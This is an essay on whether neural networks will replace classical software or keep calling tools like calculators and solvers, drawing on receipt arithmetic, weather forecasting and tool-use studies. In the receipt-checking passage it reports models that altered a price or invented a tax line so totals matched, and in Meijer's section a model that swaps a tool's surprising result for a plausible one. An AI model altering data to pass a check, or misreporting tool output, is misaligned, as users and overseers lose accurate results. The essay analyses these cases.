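# Will neural networks replace classical software, or keep calling on it?

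## What it would mean for a network to replace a program

Classical software consists of explicit instructions that a processor carries out exactly, whether a person or a machine wrote them. A neural network is a mathematical function containing many numbers, often billions, called weights. Usually a training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them over a very large set of examples until the outputs are close to correct. Networks have already replaced hand-written programs in speech recognition, translation and image recognition. Researchers disagree about whether networks will also replace spreadsheets, databases, compilers and cryptographic libraries, where one wrong digit can spoil the whole result.

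Some of that disagreement is about the word "replace", which covers several different arrangements. A small task, adding up a shopping receipt, shows how they differ.

### How a program adds a receipt

A programmer writes source code, which is text in a language such as C. A compiler, itself a program, translates that text into machine instructions, and these are tiny: copy a number from this memory address, add it to that one, jump back to an earlier instruction if any numbers remain. (Some languages use an interpreter, which carries out the source code directly. The difference doesn't matter for a receipt.) The adding part looks like this:

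```
total = 0
for price in prices:
    total = total + price
```

*DocMIDE* (Wang, Wong and Tang, 2026), a study of networks that read business documents, used a receipt with ten items, from a garlic bulb at 12.50 to an ice scraper at 38.46. With the prices in cents, the loop runs ten times and ends with a total of 19,195, or 191.95. It will produce the same total tomorrow or on a different computer.

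The cents matter because computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers. These keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest, so the order of additions can change the answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Whole numbers avoid this problem as long as they fit in the space the program reserves for them, but neural networks do nearly all their work in floating point.

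### How a network runs

A language model is a network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies them by weights and applies a simple function. In the attention layers, each position in the text also takes in information from earlier positions, in proportion to how well they match a query computed at that position. Most language models are transformers, which are networks built around attention. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token, ordinary software picks one, and the cycle repeats with that token added to the text. A model can also produce intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Later tokens can then draw on those steps, much as a person uses working on paper.

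Poggio and Buchet (2026), in *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?*, contrast classical computers with attention-based networks by how they retrieve data from memory. A classical computer fetches data by exact numerical address, while attention fetches a blend of whatever most resembles the query. They compare the network's weights to a stored program and training to the programmer. They also describe a theorem that attention-based networks can solve any problem a standard computer can, given enough time and memory. The theorem does little to settle the debate, because hardly anyone involved denies that suitable weights exist. The dispute is over whether training finds those weights and what they cost to run.

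All of this still runs on a classical program. Karpathy's *microgpt* fits a small language model into 200 lines of plain Python, including the training procedure and the loop that generates text one token at a time, and he describes everything else in larger systems as efficiency. So on present computers, even the most thorough replacement leaves in place the classical code that multiplies the matrices.

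That code also affects whether a network repeats itself. Much of the variation in a chatbot's answers is deliberate, since the software draws each token at random according to the probabilities. Engineers can remove this randomness by always taking the most likely token. Thinking Machines did this with a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, sent it the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts differed because server load affects how many requests are processed in a batch, and the batch size changes the order of the floating-point additions. This causes tiny rounding differences, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical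 Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can alter answers in the same way.

A network's output can be made repeatable. When Thinking Machines forced a constant order of addition, all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. Unrepeatability is therefore a poor argument against networks in principle, but a repeatable network may still return the same wrong total every time.

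### The same receipt without the program, and with half of it

In an end-to-end system, a single network turns the raw input into the final output, with no hand-written steps. Here, it takes a photograph of the receipt and returns the total. In the *DocMIDE* study, one fine-tuned model (a model with extra training for a particular job) copied all ten prices correctly, wrote them out as a single long sum, and gave 192.95, a dollar too much. A smaller one added six café items worth 20.25 and got 20.00. Both had skipped the intermediate additions. When Wang, Wong and Tang trained a model with rewards for listing the figures first and then adding them one at a time, accuracy across their test documents rose from 70.8% to 95.9%. These were small models, with at most four billion weights, and they acknowledge that the largest models can manage such multi-step sums.

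Long receipts are harder because every addition has to be right. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) explains that if a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets t steps right with probability pᵗ. At 99% per addition, a ten-item receipt (nine additions) comes out right about 91% of the time and a hundred-item receipt about 37%. The formula is only a first approximation, since the paper also reports that real models' accuracy per step changes over a long task and that they may correct their own mistakes. Encouragingly, the paper concludes from the formula that once steps are nearly always right, a small further gain in accuracy greatly increases the length of task a model can complete.

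In a hybrid system, the network reads the photograph and outputs ten prices, and the three-line program adds them. If a language model requests the addition while answering, the request is a tool call. The program adds the prices exactly, but the total can still be wrong if the network misreads one. In another *DocMIDE* example, a model had to subtract the minimum permitted floor area from the maximum. It read 9,700 and 9,000 instead of 70,000 and 63,000, then correctly computed the difference as 700, so a calculator would not have fixed the error.

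Splitting a task into steps is not always wise either. *DocMIDE* tested two pipelines that first transcribed the page to plain text and then gave the text to a 4-billion-weight Qwen model. They scored 36.1% and 62.8%, while the same model scored 70.8% when it looked at the page directly. Transcription discards layout, circles and arrows, which later steps cannot recover. This is a sound argument for end-to-end systems, but it applies far more to reading than to arithmetic.

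A program that checks a network's output can accept a wrong answer. In *From Recognition to Reasoning*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 10,656 real receipts and similar documents, and used ordinary scripts to check that the line items recorded by human annotators summed to the total. When they tested models on these documents, some, particularly Gemini 3 Pro (since superseded), occasionally altered a price or invented a tax line so that the items matched the printed total. A script that checks only the sum would pass such an answer.

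### Three questions inside one word

The debate tends to conflate three questions: whether a network does the work at run time, whether a network wrote the program that does it, and whether a network chooses which program to run. These are easy to distinguish in the receipt example.

| Arrangement | What adds the prices | Who or what wrote the adding code | Who or what selected it |
|---|---|---|---|
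| An old shop till | a program | a person | a person |
| A network that answers from the photograph | the network | there is none | no selection |
| An assistant that calls a calculator | a program | a person | a network |
| A new till with code from a language model | a program | a network | a person |
| An assistant that writes and runs a short script for this receipt | a program | a network | a network |

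A network has replaced the program in the strict sense only in the second row. The last row is contentious because the answer depends on what counts as replacement. Networks have taken over the job completely if the test is who writes the program, but the processor still runs classical software to do the adding.

Each column affects different things. Speed and cost per receipt depend mostly on what does the adding. Authorship affects where the bugs come from, though a faulty script written by a language model still goes wrong the same way each time, and a person can still read it, test it or prove things about it. Selection adds a failure that the old till never had, because the assistant can fail to use a calculator that works perfectly.

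### Learned weights and compiled weights

A network usually learns its weights through training, but someone can also calculate weights directly from a program so that the network carries out that program. Weights made this way are called compiled rather than learned.

The idea goes back at least to the 1990s. *Adaptive Neural Compilation* (2016) described how to rewrite any ordinary program in a restricted set of instructions and turn those into weights. Training could then push the weights towards a different algorithm that did better on the task's own measure. Later work produced RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, and Tracr, which compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* showed that a transformer with specially chosen weights, running in a loop, can emulate a simple computer. These were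 mostly tools for understanding networks. In January 2026, a survey called *The New Compiler Stack* still counted the small scale of the programs and the narrow range of operations as serious limits.

The work has since moved quickly. In March, Percepta's *Field Notes* (2026) announced a computer inside a transformer that runs C programs for millions of steps. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists projects that compiled a processor into a working Qwen model, and one that did something similar with a file system. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) explores an intermediate method, in which a language model writes another network's weights directly, without a training run.

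Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, compared learned and compiled weights in the same two small language models, using 1,200 arithmetic problems with numbers of up to six digits. Extra weights trained on 12,800 worked examples got 42.2% right in one model and 61.7% in the other, while compiled weights, which used no examples, got 99.17% and 100%. The training run was modest, so the learned scores don't show the limit of what training can do. The models ran in a 16-bit number format, which is too coarse to rule out rounding errors when a digit carries over. With the compiled part in a 32-bit format, the 99.17% score rose to 100%. Sah derives a bound that explains this: the error stays below 0.15 for column totals up to 81, and any error under 0.5 still gives the correct carry.

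Here a network has replaced a program at run time. But someone worked out the procedure in advance, as with any other program, and the weights are only the form in which that procedure runs.

### A guarantee and a success rate

Sah's 0.15 is part of a guarantee that holds for every case within stated assumptions, while Sah's 42.2% is a success rate measured on a sample.

Suppose a network adds 10,000 receipts, chosen independently and at random, without a mistake. The 95% upper bound on its error rate is still about 3 in 10,000, because if the true rate is p, the chance of 10,000 correct totals in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave surgeons the general rule that after n cases with no adverse event, for n above 30, the 95% upper bound on the risk is 3/n.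 A retailer with a million receipts a day could use a network that passed this test and still get 300 wrong totals daily. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take three billion receipts without an error.

Even this bound holds only if the receipts in use resemble those in the test, and it doesn't cover inputs that an adversary picks. There are a trillion ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 999,999. If a network adds every pair correctly except one, the chance that 10,000 random tests will include the bad pair is about one in a hundred million, but an attacker who finds that pair can submit it every time.

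A model that answers a question correctly once may also get it wrong on the next run. *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark on satellite images, tested current models three times on each of 226 questions. Each of the six leading models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, got between 11 and 28 of the questions right on some runs and wrong on others.

The three-line program supports a stronger claim. Because it adds each price exactly once, its total is right for every list of whole-number prices, even one chosen by an adversary, as long as the total fits in memory and the compiler and processor work as documented. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets a precise specification, makes this kind of argument rigorous. Most classical software has no such proof, and some networks can have one, so whether a system has a guarantee or only a success rate does not depend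 simply on whether it is a program or a network. No one can prove that a system reads crumpled receipts correctly until someone defines a correct reading in terms of pixels. The difficulty of writing that definition is a large part of why engineers use networks for the task.

Forecasts about the rest of software fall into three broad views. The first is that networks will replace it. Meijer's *Virtual Machinations* already describes language models as "neural computers" that end users can program in plain language. The second is that networks will keep calling calculators, databases and other dedicated tools, because those do exact work with fewer resources and stronger guarantees. The third is that networks will write more classical software than people ever did, and that much of it will run without calling a neural network.

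## The case that networks will take over the work of software

The best-known statement of this view is *Software 2.0*, a 2017 essay by Andrej Karpathy, who helped found the AI company OpenAI and worked on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He wrote it years before chatbots became popular, so it is mostly about networks that each do one job, such as recognising speech.

### Programming by example

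Karpathy used the term Software 1.0 for programs that people write line by line. In Software 2.0, engineers supply a goal, such as matching a set of example inputs and outputs, and the rough skeleton of a network. Training then searches for weights that meet the goal. He compared this to compiling, with the dataset and skeleton as the source code and the trained network as the finished program. If the network fails on a rare case, engineers add examples of that case and retrain instead of editing code.

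His central reason was that, for many real problems, collecting examples of the right behaviour is far easier than writing the rules. He added several practical advantages. A typical network consists mostly of two operations, multiplying matrices and replacing negative numbers with zero, so engineers have few operations to get right and chip designers can build hardware for them. Each pass through the network takes the same amount of computation and memory, so infinite loops and memory leaks are very unlikely. Engineers can also join two networks and train them further as one, whereas conventional modules keep the interfaces their programmers gave them. Most important, Karpathy wrote, networks outperform code written by people in many valuable areas, especially images, video, sound and speech.

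Only some of this applies to language models. A language model's running time grows with every token it writes, and it can repeat itself until the surrounding software stops it. The small set of operations is also of limited help, because engineers can verify that a chip multiplies matrices correctly without learning whether the weights compute the right answer.

Karpathy also listed drawbacks. In many fields, people would have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't. Networks can fail unnoticed, for instance by absorbing biases from their training data, and adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake) can fool them. He also limited his short-term forecast to tasks where engineers can test the results easily and often and the algorithm is hard to design by hand.

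### Welsh's and Meijer's versions

The computer scientist Matt Welsh went further in "The End of Programming", an opinion piece from early 2023. Welsh believed the traditional idea of writing a program was "headed for extinction", as *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding* in Communications of the ACM later recounted. Welsh expected trained systems to replace most software outside very specialised applications, and AI to write whatever simple programs people still needed. Welsh accepted that formal proof would not be possible for such systems. In a May 2023 work, *Large language models and the end of programming*, Welsh (2023) argued that people are bad at writing, maintaining and understanding programs, and that fifty years of research on programming languages had not helped.

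Meijer is more specific about how a "neural computer" would work, and his design keeps far more classical software than the name suggests. The tools a language model can call are the computer's instruction set. The model predicts each call from the previous ones, and ordinary software carries it out. Meijer compares the model to a branch predictor, the part of a processor that predicts which instructions are coming up. But the model generates the program one call at a time, whereas a branch predictor works on a program that already exists.

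Meijer also describes a weakness in this arrangement. If a weather tool returns a temperature of 10,000°F for Palo Alto, the model may report a more plausible 100°F instead. It is reasonable to doubt 10,000°F, but the same behavior would corrupt a surprising figure that was correct. His remedy is to hide the values from the model. Ordinary software stores each result under a name, the model works only with the names, and the software fills in the real values when it shows the answer to the user. So in Meijer's computer the network chooses the steps, while classical software does the exact work and prevents the network from changing the results.

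### MenuGen and Software 3.0

Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, the record of an April talk to company founders, added a third stage. In Software 3.0, people program a language model through the text and images they give it. For example, an installer is usually a script of exact commands, which grows long and complicated as it tries to cover every kind of computer. To install OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, users instead paste a block of text into an AI agent, which inspects their machine, carries out the installation and fixes problems as they come up.

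His main example is MenuGen, an app he built for restaurant menus that have no pictures. The user uploaded a photo of the menu, and the app read the names of the dishes, had an image generator draw each one, and displayed a new menu with the pictures. Karpathy said the app "shouldn't exist" after seeing someone do the whole job with one request. They gave the photo to Google's Gemini and asked it to use Nano Banana, Google's image model, to draw the dishes onto the menu.

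This is a good example of replacement in the strict sense, because the network itself turns the input into the output. But the image generator in the original app was already a network, so the change mostly removed the classical code around it. Small errors in the pictures are also harmless, because Karpathy only wanted to know roughly what the dishes might look like. Errors in the prices would matter more, and a model that redraws the menu could change a digit.

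MenuGen also had billing, which has to be exact. Its code, written by an AI agent, credited purchases by matching the customer's email address at Stripe, a payment company, with the one on their Google account. Those addresses can differ, so customers could pay and get nothing. Karpathy's fix was to give every user a permanent ID. The one-request version avoids this bug because it has no billing of its own. Google still has to track who is entitled to use Gemini, so the exact work has moved to Google's software.

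Karpathy then went much further and imagined reversing the current arrangement, in which networks run on conventional computers. The network would become the "host process", and conventional processors would assist it as coprocessors. A device might take in raw video and sound and generate a new screen for each moment, an idea that researchers have begun to test in small experiments. Networks would do most of the computing and use tools as a "historical appendage" for deterministic tasks, where the same input must always give the same output.

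Even this picture keeps classical processors for the kind of work where exactness matters most. Karpathy's measure is the share of computation that goes to networks. That share could approach 100% while ordinary programs still calculated every payroll, because payroll needs so little computation. He called the idea an extrapolation and expected it to arrive piece by piece. He also doesn't seem to expect less software in the meantime. Karpathy said his own demand for software was "growing substantially", including for apps he would use only once, according to a June post on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison (2026)).

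### What networks have already replaced

Speech recognition has changed its main method twice. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a 1970s competition, sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants that used hidden Markov models, statistical models that did more computation and relied less on such knowledge. Deep networks later replaced most of these statistical methods, and by 2017 *Software 2.0* described speech recognition as almost entirely neural. Similarly, Google began moving its translation service from phrase-based statistics to neural networks in 2016. In both fields, the programs that networks displaced were already partly learned from data.

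Weather forecasting is the best test, because forecasters can score every prediction against what happened. A conventional forecast has three stages. Data assimilation combines measurements from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations with an earlier forecast to produce the analysis, an estimate of the atmosphere's present state. A solver then uses the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate, on a grid, how that state will change. Finally, statistical corrections or finer regional models turn the result into local forecasts.

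The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) replaced the middle stage with a network in its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which went into daily operation on 25 February 2025. The physics-based system still ran beside it. According to ECMWF (2025), AIFS needs about a thousandth as much energy to make a forecast. Its errors were 5 to 15% lower than the physics system's for most variables, up to 15 days ahead, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. AIFS was also much better at predicting the paths of tropical cyclones, though it tended to underestimate their strength. It works on a coarser grid (31 km against 9 km), and ECMWF still calls the physics system "indispensable" for fine detail.

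AIFS also cannot run without the physics system, because each forecast starts from that system's analysis. ECMWF upgraded the physics system on 12 May 2026. Before the upgrade, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* that the improved analysis made the existing network's forecasts worse, because the network had learned the peculiarities of its old input along with the behaviour of the weather. They retrained it with five months of data from the new version. Even then, errors in Arctic surface temperature were up to 30% higher when measured against each system's own analysis, although the network was still generally more accurate there than the physics system when measured against observations.

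Google's WeatherNext 3, which is also in daily operation, takes over more of the forecasting process. It adds hourly satellite images to the analysis and predicts temperatures at individual locations without a separate correction step. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) report in *WeatherNext 3* that, over six weeks in July and August 2026, its upper-atmosphere forecasts scored about 10% better than those of AIFS for the first week ahead. In tests on 2024 data, its short-range forecasts of temperatures at weather stations improved on ECMWF's physics-based forecasts by up to 40%.

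*End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (Vaughan, Markou and colleagues, 2024) describes Aardvark, a research system that produces local forecasts directly from measurements. It used about 8% of the observations that conventional systems use and about a thousandth of the computing power. Aardvark beat ECMWF's main physics model on surface winds from the seventh day onwards, but was worse at predicting pressure patterns in the middle of the atmosphere for the first eight days. It was trained on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that comes from a physics-based model. ECMWF has since removed that dependence with a prototype that learned only from observations, described in *From observations to forecasts* (2026). The prototype now makes forecasts in real time, while conventional software collects the incoming measurements and converts them for the network.

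Weather forecasting is moving toward hybrid systems as well as end-to-end networks. Google's NeuralGCM uses a conventional solver for the large-scale movement of air and networks for processes too small for the grid, such as cloud formation. *Meteo, l'intelligenza artificiale sta riscrivendo la meteorologia* (Ruggieri (2026)), a November 2026 article featuring an interview with ECMWF's Peter Dueben, presents AI as having overtaken physics-based forecasts in the medium range. It names direct use of satellite data and hybrid designs as the next steps. ECMWF plans to develop its physics and AI systems together, according to its 2026 presentation to users (ECMWF (2026)).

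### Why learning won

Sutton's general explanation is that researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first but later limits the program. As computing gets cheaper, a general method that can use more of it eventually performs better. He finds this pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Sutton's examples support a narrower conclusion than the end of classical software, though. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, which is classical software, and Sutton says learning played little part in it. He treats search and learning as the two great general methods. In each of his examples, a general method beat one built on a researcher's theory of how people play chess or hear speech. The rules of addition aren't a theory of how people think, and extra computation won't improve on them.

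A second explanation is that information is lost between the parts of a system, because each part passes on only what its designers thought the next would need. Rasp and colleagues point out that the latest weather analysis is always between 6 and 12 hours old, and that conventional systems use some satellite data only indirectly, "resulting in a loss of information". In the upper atmosphere, WeatherNext 3's largest gains over its predecessor were in humidity, which suggests that the satellite images contained information the analysis had left out. Transcribing a receipt to plain text before reading it also loses information. But nothing is lost if a part passes on everything the next one needs. Once a network has read ten prices correctly, it can pass them to a calculator without loss, because the total depends only on those ten numbers.

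The third reason is that networks can handle messy inputs. People write explicit rules for data with a known structure, but the exceptions multiply when the data is speech, photographs or assorted documents. Karpathy describes using language models to turn such documents into an organised wiki, a job for which he says no conventional program existed. This is probably the strongest part of the case, but much of it concerns work that software never did, so it is as much a reason to expect computers to do more as to expect existing programs to disappear.

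### Approximate tasks and exact tasks

The programs that networks have displaced gave approximate answers. Speech recognisers got words wrong, translation programs produced clumsy sentences, and a weather model with a 9 km grid cannot represent every thundercloud. When the old system and the new one both make errors, the one with the smaller average error is usually the better choice. A forecasting centre gains if a new system is more accurate on 95 days out of 100 and less accurate on the other five. A payroll department would not benefit from a system that gets five payslips in every hundred wrong if its old program got them all right. When a task has one exact answer and a program already gets it right, a network can improve only on cost, speed or convenience.

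Average scores can mislead even in forecasting. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested three leading AI models on weather from 2018 and 2020. For 2020, they picked out every case that broke the local record for that month in the models' training data, including 162,751 heat records. Most of the AI models beat ECMWF's physics model on the full data, but the physics model was better on record heat, cold and wind at nearly every forecast range. The networks underestimated both the heat in heat records and the cold in cold records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their predictions were capped.

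Zhang and colleagues tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, which are older than the systems now in use, so newer networks may do better. But the tests did show the advantage of an explicit rule: it still applies to unprecedented cases. The equations of motion hold at temperatures no one has recorded, just as the loop that adds up a receipt works on a receipt longer than any before it.

Supporters of replacement can answer that people are inexact too. Welsh's complaint that people write and maintain programs badly is fair, but it mainly supports letting networks write the programs. It is weaker support for having networks do the arithmetic, because there they would replace processors, which add far more reliably than people do.

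They can also answer that much software does not need to be exact, which is a stronger argument. There is no single correct order for search results, or single correct picture of a dish. Many apps are largely code for moving such material between a user and a database, and MenuGen shows how quickly that code can become unnecessary. No one knows how much of the world's software falls into this group. Many applications also combine work that must be exact with work that need not be. MenuGen, for example, drew approximate pictures and charged exact amounts for them.

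Karpathy's statements fit this division fairly well. In the 2026 talk he said that traditional computers automate what people can specify in code, while language models can automate what people can verify. People specified addition long ago, and it also fails the test in *Software 2.0* that the algorithm should be hard to design by hand. To extend the case to exact tasks, its supporters would have to show that a network can do them reliably, and with so little computation that calling a separate program is not worth the trouble. That standard is demanding because an ordinary processor needs almost no computation to add up a receipt.

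## The case that networks will keep calling dedicated tools

Because exact calculation takes so few resources on an ordinary processor, many researchers expect a lasting division of labour in which networks process messy input and determine what needs computing, while dedicated tools such as calculators, databases, compilers and proof checkers do the exact work.

### How a tool call works

Suppose a language model has read ten prices off a receipt. It writes a request in an agreed format, with the name of a calculator, the ten prices, and a marker that ends the request. When the marker appears, the software running the model pauses generation, passes the prices to the calculator, and appends the result, 191.95, to the text. The model then resumes generating and can use 191.95 like anything else in its context (the text it is working from).

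When a network uses a calculator, it writes a request, classical software does the calculation and returns the result, and the network takes it in. The network can therefore misread a price before the calculation or miscopy the total afterward.

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, showed that a model could learn to do this with very little human help. They gave a model with 6.7 billion weights a few examples of calls to each of five tools, including a calculator, a calendar and a Wikipedia search engine. The model then inserted possible calls into ordinary web text, and software ran them. To decide which calls were useful, the researchers measured the model's loss on the words that followed, a number that is higher the less probable the model found those words. They kept a call only if

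L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

Here L⁺ is the loss when the model has the call and its result, L⁻ is the lower of two losses, one with no call and one with the call but no result, and τ is a threshold. One example sentence reports that 400 out of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test, and a calculator result of 0.29 makes "29%" easier to predict. The last step was to train the model on the text with the surviving calls left in.

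On three sets of fill-in-the-fact questions, Toolformer beat GPT-3, a model about 25 times larger. It called a question-answering tool in 98.1% of cases. That tool was itself a neural network, so evidence that tools help does not always support the case for classical software.

Toolformer's filter favoured calls that made text predictable, whether or not they solved a problem. More recent training uses reinforcement learning to reward results. The model attempts a task many times, and training raises the probability of whatever led to success. For example, in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) gave an 8-billion-weight Qwen model a Python interpreter and 10,000 maths problems. They rewarded correct final answers without showing the model where to use Python.

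The trained model tended to write about 4,000 tokens of reasoning before it first ran any code, so Lin and Xu tried adding a bonus for earlier calls. This made training collapse. The procedure scored each attempt against the others at the same problem. When all of them were correct, only the bonus distinguished them, so about half counted as failures. A revised bonus that could never outweigh correctness moved the first call to about 1,000 tokens and raised the average number of calls per problem from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy on a US mathematics competition stayed the same.

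### Why tools might last

In *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) defined a compound AI system as one that tackles a task with several interacting components, such as repeated model calls, a search engine or other outside tools. They expected such systems to remain a leading approach even as models improved, partly because better engineering can be cheaper than more training. In their hypothetical example, tripling a model's training budget raises its success rate on programming contest problems from 30% to 35%, while generating many programs and testing each one raises it to 80%. Google's AlphaCode 2 worked roughly like this, generating up to a million candidate programs per problem and then filtering them.

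They also argued that some requirements are hard to meet inside a network. A company may want an assistant to answer each employee's questions using only the files that employee is allowed to see, but training exposes a model to all of its training data at once. They wrote that it is also nearly impossible to guarantee that a model will avoid a particular behaviour, whereas a developer can filter its output.

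The access example strongly supports classical software, because a permission has one right answer and a database can enforce it. The general forecast about compound systems is weaker support, because its definition includes a system that calls one network 32 times and returns the most common answer. Compound systems could therefore become common even if networks stopped using calculators.

Tools also make a system harder to train, as Zaharia and colleagues acknowledge. Developers can train a network as a whole because they can calculate how a small change to any weight would affect the output, but they can't do this calculation through a search engine or a Python interpreter. One answer is reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for the final result. Another is DSPy, a framework that automatically adjusts the instructions given to each component. Zaharia is still working on this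 problem. The computing society ACM (2026) describes his current research as building reliable agents, and names DSPy and a related method called GEPA.

Stephen Wolfram, who created the Wolfram Language for mathematics and data, has a more theoretical reason. He has long argued that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn the outcome is to carry out every step. A standard transformer does a limited amount of computation per token, so it can't finish a long computation of this kind in a single token, however well trained it is. In *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems*, a product launch from February 2026, Wolfram describes language models as broad and impressive but imprecise, and offers his language as the general tool that supplies "deep computation and precise knowledge". He recalls that in 2023 people still asked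 whether models would need tools at all, and thinks the past three years have largely settled the question.

Wolfram sells the tool he recommends. Computational irreducibility also means only that something has to carry out the steps. A network could do that by writing out every step, so the argument depends on how much computation that takes.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that AI needs neurosymbolic methods, which combine networks with the manipulation of explicit symbols according to rules. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) calls this combination the most promising route to systems that both recognise patterns and reason reliably. In April, Marcus argued in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code is an example. He cited leaked source code, including a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points that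 he describes as classical symbolic AI. By May, he was calling the industry's use of such tools "absolute vindication" in a post on X (Marcus, 2026).

The leaked code shows that Claude Code contains a lot of hand-written logic, but not that this logic is why the product works well. Showing that would require comparing different networks inside the same software. Marcus also counts any model that runs code as neurosymbolic. He has clearly won by that standard, but it is a low one, since every language model already depends on a classical program to choose and append its tokens.

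Sutton, whose *Bitter Lesson* is one of the main texts for the opposing view, has not changed his mind. In an article in Scientific American, he called adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element" probably a mistake. He and Marcus may disagree less than it seems, because Sutton's historical examples give no reason to stop using calculators. His objection applies more strongly to hand-written rules that tell an agent how to do its work.

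### What a tool makes reachable

Lin and Xu tried to prove that tools extend what a language model can do. A model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so they ask which solutions it produces with at least a minimum probability, ε. Their first proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary device that assigns every input a random string of m bits and always returns the same string for the same input. Suppose a solution has to include one of these strings. A model connected to the oracle can look it up, while the same model without the connection has to guess:

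P(text alone) = P(with tool) × 2⁻ᵐ

With 256 bits, the last factor is about one in 10⁷⁷. If ε lies between the two probabilities, the model can reach the solution only with the tool. Adding the tool doesn't put any solution out of reach, because a model can always leave it unused.

This proof is rather easy because, by definition, no procedure can work out the oracle's output, so a text-only model can't either. Lin and Xu present the oracle as an idealised version of real hash functions such as SHA-256, which turn any input into a short, scrambled string. But SHA-256 is a published procedure that a network could in principle follow step by step. Arithmetic also follows known procedures, so the proof fits it less well than it fits looking up records in a private database.

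Lin and Xu's second theorem is about length. Let B be the token limit, counting the prompt, the model's own text and everything that passes to and from the tool. A strategy is feasible if the model can produce at least one text that carries it out within B tokens. Suppose the task is to check every whole number up to N for some property. A Python loop takes a few dozen tokens whether N is a hundred or ten million, while writing out the checks takes at least one token per number. So for any limit B, there is an N at which the loop is still feasible and writing out the checks isn't. Lin and Xu's own models could use at most 16,384 tokens per response.

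Several assumptions matter here:

- Only tokens count, so the tool's running time and memory are free.
- The input has to be short or already stored somewhere. Lin and Xu give the example of solving 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns with one line of code, but those equations have a million coefficients, and typing them into the request would use up any ordinary budget.
- The text-only model has to write out its steps. A network that could run for longer between tokens would need a separate analysis.

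The theorem also applies to a given strategy, and a model may be able to reach the same answer with a different one. To add the numbers from 1 to N, for example, it can skip the loop and use the formula N(N + 1)/2, which takes a few tokens. The theorem still holds because the formula is a different strategy, but the model has solved the problem without a tool. The limit is serious when no such shortcut exists, which is the case Wolfram has in mind.

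Lin and Xu gave each model 256 attempts at each of 512 very hard maths problems. If both figures are shares of the whole set, the tool-using model alone solved 15.4% of the problems, and the text-only model alone solved 1.8%. The tool-using model led by about nine percentage points even on problems that depend mostly on insight. But it had gone through extra reinforcement learning, while the text-only model was the original Qwen model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tool.

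### When a solver helps

Pati, Li and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *MathConstraint*, testing the same models with and without Python. Their problems are puzzles with strict conditions, such as placing marks on a ruler so that no two pairs are the same distance apart. A model must either give a solution or state correctly that none exists. The benchmark's generator starts from a formal version of each problem, uses a solver (a program that searches for values meeting a list of conditions) to find the true answer, and writes the problem out in English. To grade a proposed solution, the benchmark puts it into the formal version and runs the solver again.

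The main set has 329 problems of 39 types. Pati and colleagues included a problem only if at least one of six leading models had failed it, which lowers the scores. In the tool condition, models could run Python with general-purpose solvers for up to eight rounds. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones have since surpassed them.

| Model | Correct without tools | Correct with tools | Failures on length, without tools | Failures on length, with tools |
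|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% | 55 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 77.5% | 128 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 70.5% | 16 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 72.9% | 31 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.5% | 41.3% | 135 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5% | 36.5% | 0 | 0 |

Sonnet gained the most, 52 points, but it ran without extended thinking, the setting that lets it reason at length before answering. Without tools, it was right 72% of the time about whether a solution existed, but it usually failed to produce a valid one. Python did the searching that Sonnet would otherwise have had to do in text. GPT-5.5, which ran with high reasoning effort, gained 14 points. Its average cost per problem also fell, from 28 cents to 15, because running code replaced long stretches of reasoning.

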